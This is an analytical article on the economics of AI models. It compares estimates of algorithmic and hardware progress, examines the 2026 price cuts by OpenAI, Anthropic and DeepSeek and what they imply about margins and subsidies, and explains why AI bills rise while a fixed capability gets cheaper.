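Saad-Falcon and colleagues divide a 5.3-fold rise in accuracy per watt over two years into a 3.1-fold gain from models and a 1.7-fold gain from hardware. The 3.1 matches Gundlach and colleagues' annual estimate for algorithms only by coincidence, because the equivalent annual gain is the square root of 3.1, or about 1.8. In their conclusion, Gundlach and colleagues compare the energy study with the 1.7-fold annual fall they found for the weakest models, which is a closer match.

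The two studies also measure different things. The 3.1 is the 2025 success rate divided by the 2023 rate, so it measures how many more questions the newer model answered, not how much cheaper it became to answer the same ones. Because the 2023 rate was 23.2%, the ratio could never exceed about 4.3, whatever happened to costs.

Hardware looks much more important when we measure energy per answer instead of power. Power is the rate of energy use, so a chip that draws the same power but finishes in half the time uses half the energy. Accuracy per joule of energy rose 18-fold, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a 3.1-fold gain to models and a 5.9-fold gain to hardware.

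That split probably overstates hardware's share. The model's part is the ratio of success rates, so the hardware part includes everything else. Some of the time saved must come from GPT-OSS 120B having only about 5 billion active parameters, compared with about 13 billion for Mixtral. The chip comparison also covers more than two years of progress, because Nvidia's data sheet for the 2023 chip dates from March 2019.

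Energy is also only one part of a host's costs, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran questions one at a time for this comparison, not in batches. Their study supports the general finding that models and chips both improved quickly, but it can't confirm that the cost of serving a model with a given score fell threefold each year.

### Progress in training is a different quantity

Another well-known estimate is also close to threefold a year, but it concerns training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how quickly developers reduced the computation needed to train a model to a given loss. It used the results of 231 models, released between 2012 and 2023, on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection.

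Their method extends the formula that relates loss to parameters and training text:

L = A / (N × e^(g × t))^α + B / (D × e^(h × t))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The rates g and h measure how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so the computation needed for a given loss falls at the rate g + h. If better methods doubled both the effective number of parameters and the effective number of tokens every 16 months, that computation would halve every eight months.

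Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. They found no strong evidence that progress had sped up. Their estimate excludes improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason, and it doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

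Ho and colleagues also estimate that algorithms contributed only 5% to 40% of the improvement in model performance, and that larger models and more data contributed the rest. The 48% and 70% shares in Gundlach and colleagues' decomposition are compatible with this estimate because they measure contributions to the falling cost of reaching a fixed score, not to the improvement of the best models.

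The two threefold rates also don't confirm each other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gain in training efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computation, to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer that language models use today. Most of the rest came from adopting Chinchilla's ratio of training text to parameters. Developers had adopted both before April 2024, so neither change can explain a fall in running costs over the following 19 months.

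A later forum analysis produced a much higher rate for training. It tracked the least computation any model needed to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. The median fall in required computation across score levels was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. Rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two models. Critics suggested that inefficient early models had inflated the result. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B reduced the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold.

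This analysis measures how quickly developers catch up with an earlier model, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Developers catching up can distill the earlier model or train on text it generated, and they already know the goal is achievable. The analysis also counts the benefit of later training and long reasoning, but generally not the computation they require.

| Estimate | Held fixed | What falls | Annual reduction factor |
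|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on ordinary text | Computation for the main training run | 2.8 |
| Forum analysis | Average score on ten benchmarks | Computation for the main training run | 16 to 60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | Cost of running the model, after adjusting for hardware and competition | About 3 |

An improvement can affect the costs of training and running a model differently. If a developer finds a way for a model to learn as much from half the text, training takes half the computation but every answer costs the same. Speculative decoding lowers the cost of an answer without changing training. Teaching a model to reason at length can raise its score with little extra training, but it makes each answer longer.

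The forum analysis compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with its Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later. The newer model did better on benchmarks and took about a tenth of the computation to train. But it cost more to use, because it wrote many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token.

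## What do prices reveal about margins, subsidies and price wars?

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its GPT-5.6 family, by 80%. Input fell from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens, and output from $6 to $1.20. The model did not change, so the same performance now cost customers a fifth as much.

A study of benchmark prices records such a cut the same way it records a better model. Yet the savings OpenAI has quantified would justify a cut of only about 30%. The rest of the cut must have come from savings it has not quantified, a thinner margin, or both.

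### How the cut affects the 725-fold example

The best-known example of falling AI costs ends with Luna scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye don't specify which of Luna's prices they used, but it was probably the lower one. Suppose a question and its four options take 200 tokens. At the original price, the input would cost $0.0002, and the remaining $0.0002 would buy 33 output tokens, or about 25 words. At the reduced price, the input would cost $0.00004, and the remaining $0.00036 would buy 300 output tokens. A small model could reason briefly about a hard science question in 300 tokens, but it would have almost no room to do so in 33.

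If the study used the lower price, Luna was already 145 times cheaper than the starting model before the cut, and the cut added the last factor of five. Without the cut, the annual rate of decline over the 18 months would be about 28-fold instead of 81-fold. The 145-fold fall is close to the 140-fold fall that the study's age pattern predicts for 18 months, so the cut would explain why this example looked so extreme.

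The price of a fixed level of capability may have fallen less than fivefold that day, because a model at least as capable as Luna could already have been selling for less than Luna's old price. DeepSeek had charged 28 cents per million output tokens for V4 Flash since April.

OpenAI's own comparison depends just as heavily on the price cut. OpenAI says in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that Luna matches the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, a 17-fold fall. At the previous day's price, the figure would have been 30%, a 3.3-fold fall.

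### Did Luna become cheaper to run?

OpenAI presented the price cut as passing on efficiency gains, which it had described the day before in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, had rewritten the low-level programs that run the models' arithmetic, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%. It had also improved the small draft model used for speculative decoding, which made token generation over 15% more efficient.

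If the two gains multiply, they cut the cost to 0.8 ÷ 1.15, or 70% of its earlier level. OpenAI adds that spreading requests more evenly over its chips "dramatically reduced" costs, but gives no figure. For costs to fall by 80% overall, this and any other improvements would have had to cut the remaining cost by 71%.

The cuts were also uneven. A table in the forum thread *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna* shows that OpenAI cut mid-sized Terra's price by 20% and left Sol's unchanged. Gains in shared serving software should help all three models, though Luna may have benefited more than the others, and OpenAI offered Sol customers a new mode with up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price. OpenAI also said the new prices reflected years of improvements, but savings made before Luna went on sale can explain its later price cut only if the original price was well above cost.

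OpenAI was considering lower prices before it published this explanation. On June 11, *OpenAI may cut prices before Anthropic does, report says* (The News International, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company was weighing steep cuts to win back business customers from Anthropic. On July 15, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a 75% cut for its flagship software to counter Claude and cheap Chinese models. Price cuts often come months after a launch, but OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 prices after three weeks (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026).

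DeepSeek was Luna's most obvious competitor. Its V4 Flash cost 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output when it came out in April, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). With three-to-one weights, Luna cost 13 times as much as V4 Flash before the cut and 2.6 times as much after it. Woolf also notes that Luna at its old price would have done worse than DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Latent Space found that after the cut, Luna did better than models from DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers on Artificial Analysis's measure of cost per task, so the cut was about as large as OpenAI needed to overtake them.

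It is less clear how many customers OpenAI was losing to Chinese models. Stenlund (2026), in *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot were gaining ground among companies in the United States and Europe. In May, V4 Flash became the most-used model on OpenRouter, according to VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek's radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley's token moat*. But Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that only 3.6% of businesses using Ramp, an American spending-management company, paid for open-weight or Chinese models.

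DeepSeek's own sales are small too. A chart in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts its annualized revenue at $1 billion, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. Revenue understates how much DeepSeek's models are used, since a dollar buys about 46 times as many tokens from V4 Flash as from Claude Opus 5.5, and other companies can host DeepSeek's models and keep the revenue. A competitor can also push prices down without winning many customers, as long as customers could easily switch to it.

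### The cuts from July to December

The main reductions, pieced together from Woolf and the weblog of Willison (2026), are below. Prices are for a million input and output tokens.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Earlier price | New price | Same model as before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | Yes |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | Yes |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20, for three months | Yes |
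| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | No, replaces Opus 5 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 | No, replaces GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 | No, replaces GPT-5.6 Luna |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | No, replaces Fable 5.1 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | No, replaces GPT-6 Astra |

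Only OpenAI cut the prices of models already on sale. In August, Anthropic cancelled a planned increase by making the launch price of Claude Sonnet 5 permanent. Its price reductions came with new models, which may cost less to run. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5" and that the price reflected this.

The timing and prices suggest that the companies were also watching each other. Anthropic and OpenAI released their September 22 models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). In November, both cut the price of their most expensive general model by 20%, to $8 for input and $40 for output. By then, GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all cost 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output.

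Three companies with different models and different chips are unlikely to have identical costs. Their models also use very different numbers of tokens. In the Artificial Analysis results that Willison reproduces, Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember score about the same at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, but Haiku costs about 25 cents a task and Ember about 12 cents. The list prices also match only for shorter prompts. Haiku's price rises fivefold above 100,000 tokens, while Luna's input price doubles only above 272,000. The companies seem to have matched the prices that customers compare most easily, which is good evidence of competition but doesn't show whether any of them sells below cost.

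Google launched two of its Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, at $2 and $10, and scheduled those prices to double to $4 and $20 on December 1. A threshold study would treat a temporary price like this as a permanent fall in the cost of reaching the model's score.

### An earlier price war

Chinese companies had already fought a price war in 2024. *Prices Tumble*, DeepLearning.AI's review of the year, reports that Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long to 6 cents per million tokens and ByteDance cut the price of Doubao to 11 cents. Baidu made two of its Ernie models free. Only the free models were clearly priced below cost, because every token costs something to produce. In the United States, the price of GPT-4o fell from $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in May to $2.50 and $10 in August.

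Du dates a market-wide change in price trends to May 2024, when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 came out, and interprets it as a shift from price cuts driven by technology to ones driven by competition. The statistical test compares price trends before and after each candidate date and picks the date with the largest difference. It has only 16 prices from before the break, and searching for the best date makes the result look more significant than it is. The test also doesn't show that competition caused the break, since GPT-4o was new technology as well as a cheaper product.

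Du also estimates that the technological frontier moved outward about fourfold during 2024. But the estimate compares models' quality with their prices, not their costs, so a company that accepted a lower margin would appear to have advanced the technology.

A standard measure of market concentration adds up the squares of all companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. By Du's figures, the score fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" because it scores below 2,500, but US regulators lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800 in their 2023 guidelines, and the market is still above that. The companies therefore had more serious rivals than in 2023, but few enough for each to follow the others' prices closely.

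### What businesses actually paid

List prices don't reflect what customers choose to buy or the discounts they negotiate. Several indices instead divide spending by the number of tokens.

| Index | Starting price per million tokens | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, reported in September | $1.15 in March 2026 | $0.68 | 41% |
| Ramp, reported in October | $1.22 in late February | About $0.63 | 48% |
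| Silicon Data, reported in October | $2.07 in late May | About $0.95 | 54% |
| Vercel, reported in October | April, no dollar figure | – | 57% |

Roytburg reports the first of these figures, and Phillips (2026) reports the next two in *The AI boom has a new complication*. Woolf cites the figure from Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to different models. Ramp's two starting prices differ slightly, perhaps because Ramp revised its data.

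Phillips gives three explanations for the fall: OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices, customers switched to cheaper models, and agents made more use of cached input. None of the indices separates these effects, but it is possible to set some limits on how much they contributed.

Between early August and September, frontier models' share of Ramp customers' usage fell from 53% to 45%. If the average prices of frontier models and of other models had stayed the same, this shift would have lowered the overall average price by at most 15% (1 − 45 ÷ 53), even if the other models had been free. Over roughly the same weeks, the average price fell by 38% for OpenAI's customers and 22% for Anthropic's. Most of OpenAI's decline must therefore have come from something else, such as lower list prices, more caching or switching among the cheaper models.

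Anthropic's 22% is harder to attribute to list prices. Woolf's timeline shows no price cut for an existing Anthropic model in those weeks, but it does include Fable 5.1, released on September 1 with cached input at 25 cents per million tokens, a quarter of Fable 5's price. Changes in how customers used the models probably explain much of the rest.

Part of the decline came before the price war. OpenAI's average price was 48 cents in September and Anthropic's was 90 cents, which implies prices of about 77 cents and $1.15 on August 1. If the two companies' shares of tokens stayed constant, their combined average was about 95 cents on August 1, and about a third of the fall since March, on a logarithmic scale, had already happened. Zhu's index of list prices was flat over the first seven months of the year, which suggests that customers' choices caused much of the early decline.

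An invented example shows how strongly these choices can affect the average. Suppose a frontier model costs $5 for new input, 50 cents for cached input and $25 for output, and a cheaper model costs a fifth as much in each category. At first, 90% of tokens are cached input, 8% are new input and 2% are output.

| Change | Average price per million tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None, with 53% of tokens from the frontier model | $0.84 | – |
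| Frontier share falls to 45% | $0.76 | 10% |
| Cached share rises to 95%, with 4% new input and 1% output | $0.58 | 31% |
| Frontier model's list prices fall by 20% | $0.70 | 17% |
| All three | $0.43 | 48% |

Caching has the largest effect on the average price per token, even though list prices stay the same. It doesn't necessarily save the customer money. An agent that rereads its whole conversation before each step adds many cheap cached tokens to the total, which lowers the average price but raises the bill.

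Woolf estimates that Fable 5.1's cheaper cached input cut the cost of using the model for programming by 70% to 75%, because cached input makes up 96% to 99% of what agents consume. That would be right if those percentages are shares of spending, but the saving is smaller if they are shares of tokens. For example, if 97% of tokens are cached input, 2% are new input and 1% are output, the average price falls by 44%, from $1.67 to 94 cents. A benchmark run with Gemini 4 Argon suggests that the distinction matters, since cached input accounted for only $264 of the $2,407 bill.

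Some discounts don't appear in list prices or token indices. According to Willison, Anthropic and then OpenAI began in October to give subscribers who pay $100 to $500 a month the same amount in API credits. A subscriber who uses all the credits gets the chatbot and coding tools at no extra charge.

### What it costs to produce a token

Among the major developers, DeepSeek has published an unusually detailed account of its serving costs. On March 1, 2025, it described 24 hours of running its V3 and R1 models on an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip an hour, the chips cost $87,072. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, so the average cost was 11 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together.

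At R1's list prices, DeepSeek would have earned $562,027 from those tokens. It reported a theoretical profit margin of 545%, calculated by dividing profit by cost. The more common definition divides profit by revenue, which gives 84.5%. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower, because V3 cost less than R1, the chatbot was free and customers paid less at night. Still, about 15% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the rent. The calculation leaves out training and salaries.

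These figures make it unlikely that R1's low price depended on a subsidy. R1 cost 55 cents per million input tokens when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1, its first reasoning model. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models came from market power, not cost. DeepSeek's account supports Du's argument about R1, but it doesn't establish o1's margin, because OpenAI's model may have been larger or less efficient.

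The prices of independent hosts offer another way to test whether a developer is selling below cost. Willison notes that DeepSeek released V4 Pro and V4 Flash under a license that lets anyone run them. A developer might sell below cost to attract users, but a host with no model of its own to promote has much less reason to. If several such hosts sold V4 Flash at or below DeepSeek's price for a long time, that price would probably cover the cost of serving it. Competition among hosts could also bring the price close to that cost, as seems to have happened with Llama 3.

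Comparisons between different models are less informative. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a post by the publisher of a price index covering 44 sellers, finds that open models cost 81% less than closed ones on equivalent platforms. Closed models may have higher margins, but they may also be larger.

DeepSeek also cut the price of V4 Pro without changing the model. It offered a temporary 75% discount, then made it permanent in May 2026. V4 Pro needs only about a quarter of its predecessor's computation per token on long texts, which The State of AI, a website for business readers, cites as evidence that the discounted model was not a loss leader. But the model already had that advantage when DeepSeek set the original price, so the discount must reflect something else, such as a lower margin, better serving software or an expectation of cheaper chips.

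### Why operating losses don't prove a subsidy

A company can lose money overall and still earn a profit on every token it sells:

operating result = tokens sold × (price − serving cost) − other costs

The other costs include training, research, salaries and free users. Suppose a company earns $10 billion from tokens and spends $5 billion serving the customers who buy them, $2 billion on free users, and $7 billion on training and research. It loses $4 billion, though it sells tokens for twice what they cost to serve. If it stopped selling them, it would lose $9 billion. An overall loss therefore doesn't prove that a company sells tokens below cost. An overall profit doesn't prove that it sells every model above cost either, because it can use the margin on one model to sell another at a loss.

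Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, suggested adding AI companies' losses to their prices, and expected this to make the measured decline much flatter. But adding the whole loss would mix the cost of developing future models into the cost of running current ones. And a constant subsidy, like a constant markup, would not change the rate of decline.

Even a very large change in margins could explain only part of the long-run decline in prices. Suppose sellers charged ten times their serving cost in 2023 and half their serving cost in 2026. Prices would have fallen 20-fold relative to costs, or 2.7-fold a year. If prices fell 13-fold a year overall, a 4.8-fold annual decline would remain after accounting for margins. If the same change in margins happened within a single year, it could more than account for a 13-fold fall. Changes in margins can therefore distort estimates that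 cover a few months, or an example that ends on the day of a price cut, much more than a three-year trend. The competition factors that Gundlach and colleagues calculated use prices up to November 2025 and include none of the 2026 cuts.

### Competing explanations for the 2026 cuts

Four explanations are possible, and they can all be partly true. Different evidence would support each one.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
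|---|---|
| Serving became more efficient | Cost per token for the same model fell as much as its price |
| Sellers accepted thinner margins | Price fell more than serving cost but stayed above it |
| Sellers subsidized tokens | Price fell below the cost of serving an additional customer |
| Sellers had spare capacity | Chips stood idle before the cut, and prices rose again once they were busy |

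Spare capacity is the least convincing explanation for OpenAI's July cut. A company that has already paid for its chips can gain by selling idle time cheaply, because an extra customer costs it little. But OpenAI wrote the day before the cut that demand was growing faster than capacity, and the rise in H100 rents by September also suggests a shortage. A company whose chips are idle only at night could discount those hours, as DeepSeek did in 2025, without cutting its price all day.

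Efficiency gains clearly contributed to the price cuts. OpenAI has described specific improvements, and Anthropic says Opus 5.5 takes less computing than the model it replaced. But the quantified gains are much smaller than Luna's 80% price cut, and the uneven cuts across OpenAI's models suggest that it was also responding to competitors. The simplest explanation for the rest of Luna's cut is a thinner margin. Luna need not be subsidized, because its original price may have been several times its cost.

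OpenAI and Anthropic also have reasons to avoid selling below cost for long. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) notes that both need to show investors a sustainable business before they go public. But a company preparing to go public may also accept losses for a while to keep its customers. A company's overall profit or loss doesn't show whether it sells a particular model below cost. To show that, a developer would have to publish the model's serving costs and revenue before and after a price cut, with free use counted separately.

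Ramp's spending data may be an earlier sign of pressure on margins. In August and September, businesses on its platform used more tokens but spent no more on them. If that continues, sellers will have to reduce their cost per token as fast as their average price falls, or their margins will shrink.

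## Why do AI bills rise while a given capability gets cheaper?

A customer's bill depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs 2 cents. A year later, a new model costs $1 per million tokens and can do a harder task, but uses 200,000 tokens on it. The harder task costs 20 cents, ten times as much as the old task did. If the new model also needs 2,000 tokens for the old task, that task now costs a fifth of a cent.

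Gundlach and colleagues use the same two ratios to explain their second main result. The cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The second range is wide partly because the data contain only seven record-holders on GPQA Diamond and five each on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

By late 2025, running some models on SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI had already spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues worry that if such costs keep rising, only customers with large budgets will be able to use the best models.

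### How much progress came from higher spending?

If newer models score higher partly because they cost more to run, a chart of scores over time exaggerates how much better the technology has become. To measure this, Gundlach and colleagues fit two regressions to the same models:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α + β × t

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α + β × t + γ × log₁₀(cost)

As before, s is the share of right answers and t is the time in years. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. In the first regression, β is the total yearly gain. In the second, it is the gain among models that cost the same to run. (The paper writes only "log" for the cost term, but its results are consistent with each other only in base 10.)

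For models on the price-performance frontier, the results are:

| Benchmark | Yearly gain, ignoring cost | Yearly gain at the same cost | Reduction | Gain from spending ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% | 0.73 |
| AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% | 1.50 |

A model that answers half of GPQA Diamond correctly has log-odds of 0. A gain of 1.30 in a year would raise its score to 79%, while a gain of 0.68 would raise it only to 66%. About half of the measured progress on this test was therefore associated with higher spending. The share falls to about a third if we start from the record-holders, whose log-odds rose by 1.00 a year.

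The smaller reductions on the other two benchmarks don't mean that spending helps less there. Spending ten times as much adds more to the log-odds on both than it does on GPQA Diamond. The difference is in how fast costs rose. When the regression leaves out cost, it credits time with the effect of any spending that rose alongside it, so

difference between the two gains = γ × yearly rise in log₁₀(cost)

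On GPQA Diamond, the difference is 0.62 and γ is 0.57, so log₁₀(cost) rose by 0.62 / 0.57 ≈ 1.09 a year, a 12-fold annual increase in cost. The same calculation gives about a twofold annual increase on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. The two smaller reductions are also uncertain, because the standard error of the yearly gain is 0.63 on AIME and 0.57 on SWE-bench Verified, larger than the differences being measured. The regressions show only that cost and scores rose together, and the expensive models could have been better for other reasons.

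### Ord's case that reinforcement learning makes answers expensive

The philosopher Toby Ord reached nearly the opposite view of reinforcement learning in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed Anthropic had built it from. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only 6 points higher when Ord compared the two at the same output length. The other 28 points came from writing up to 30 times as many tokens. Longer outputs accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on the mock AIME.

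A difference in method may explain why that last figure seems to conflict with the small effect of cost that Gundlach and colleagues found on the same mathematics test. Ord counted tokens for a single pair of models, while Gundlach's team counted dollars across many models over 19 months. Long reasoning could have produced the first big jump in scores before cheaper reasoning models brought the cost back down.

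Ord then asked whether more training could replace long outputs. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also from October 2025, he used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Using 100 times as much computation for each answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much of it.

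At first, developers could afford such increases. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of training a model, ten times as much adds only 10%. But once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord thought developers were close to that point and would have to rely for further gains on longer outputs, which, unlike training, add to the cost of every use.

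### Denain's reply

In his February 2026 reply to Ord for Epoch AI, Denain agreed that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but disagreed that the cost would last. Ord had looked at the best models available at their release, and Denain argued that their capabilities would soon get cheaper.

Denain's main example is FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting reached the same score with about 5 million, or 8.6 times fewer. Denain put the cost saving at only about threefold, so each token cost almost three times as much. A threefold saving in eight months is about 5.2-fold a year, at the low end of his general estimate of 5- to 10-fold.

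Denain also imagined that rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model would cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it. If the cost fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

He considered Ord's 10,000-fold figure weak too. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. In another study, at a much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another, so better methods could change the ratio.

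Ord and Denain can both be right about costs, because Ord is describing the newest capability and Denain a fixed one. For example, each year's newest capability could cost three times as much per task at launch as the previous year's did, while the cost of any existing capability falls tenfold a year.

| Capability | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 | Cost in year 3 | Cost in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
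| New in year 1 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| New in year 2 | – | $3.00 | $0.30 | $0.03 |
| New in year 3 | – | – | $9.00 | $0.90 |

A customer who always buys the newest capability pays $1, $3 and $9 per task in three successive years. One who always waits a year pays 10 cents, 30 cents and 90 cents. Waiting cuts the bill by 90%, but the bill still triples every year. Denain's argument shows that any particular task will become cheap, but not that bills will stop rising for customers who keep moving on to harder tasks.

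### Are models becoming more expensive compared with people?

A harder task may be worth a higher price if a person would also have charged more to do it. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used a METR chart to estimate what models cost per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human software engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. Models on the chart with longer horizons had higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that these costs were rising exponentially. He warned that METR had estimated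 the OpenAI costs from the price of o1, so the true figures could be several times lower.

*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes spending more because the task is bigger from spending more relative to what a person would cost to do the same work. Only the second kind of increase brings a model closer to being uneconomical.

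A more detailed analysis on the same blog tested this with METR's records of individual tasks. For each model, it divided the cost of successful runs on tasks close to the model's time horizon by the cost of paying a person to do them. The typical ratio was about 3%, and it did not rise from one leading model to the next. Limiting the AI's cost to a quarter or even a thirty-second of the human cost hardly slowed progress, and time horizons still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months.

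The analysis also convincingly explains Ord's higher figures. He divided the largest amount a model could spend on any one task by its time horizon. But METR's estimate of the horizon also depends on successes on much longer tasks, so the spending limit has to be high enough to cover those. For GPT-5, he in effect divided the price of a four-hour task by about an hour and a half. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks typically cost $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10.

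The cost per task can rise steeply even if a model's cost stays at the same share of the human cost. At $120 an hour, a half-hour task costs $60 when a person does it and $1.80 when a model does it at 3% of the human cost. If the time horizon doubles every three months, models can do eight-hour tasks a year later. An eight-hour task costs $960 with a person and $28.80 with a model, so the model's cost per task has risen 16-fold but is still 3% of the human cost. Questions in benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond don't get longer, so when the cost of a record score rises there, the model is doing more work on questions of the same size.

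The 3% figure covers only successful runs, and models are more likely to succeed on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failures raised the ratio for OpenAI's early reasoning models but hardly changed it for most others. If a model succeeds half the time and its failures cost as much as its successes, each success costs 6% of the human price instead of 3%. The figure also leaves out the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

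One reader of the Redwood post objected more broadly that engineers spend much of their time working out what a task requires. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, so costs could rise faster than task length in ordinary work.

There is some evidence for this on open-ended problems. METR (2026) asked six AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made more than 30 times faster. People needed roughly $2,500 worth of labor for each further 1% improvement. The agents were better value than people only up to budgets between zero and about $3,000, depending on the model. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would have saved little. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the test left out the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which might have done better.

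### Spending and use in 2026

Business spending on AI grew rapidly until the summer of 2026, then almost stopped growing. Average monthly spending on tokens among businesses using Ramp rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to the data company YipitData (2026).

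A small group of companies accounts for most of this. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that the top 1% of businesses typically spent $7,400 per employee on AI in July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* later raised that figure to about $8,000. The median business spent $11.95. In August, the top 1% cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%, which could partly reflect summer holidays.

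After two months of flat token spending, total AI spending rose 1.65% in October to a new record, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). At that monthly pace, spending would rise 22% in a year. The 13-fold rise covers only tokens, but that difference is far too small to explain the slowdown.

Many commentators compare the growth in AI use to the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. The paradox is about how much people use, which can rise without total spending rising. Ramp's average price per token fell 41% between March and September, so its customers could use 69% more tokens for the same money. Phillips (2026) makes this distinction in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* and reports that token use kept growing rapidly while spending slowed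 sharply.

Cloud companies have meanwhile continued to invest for much higher demand. Phillips reported in October that the largest American ones were on course to spend $800 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expected $1.1 trillion in 2027. This spending reflects what the companies expect customers to buy, so it can keep growing for a while even if customers' bills don't.

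### Harder tasks, more use and newer models

A customer's total spending is the product of three quantities:

spending = number of tasks × tokens per task × average price per token

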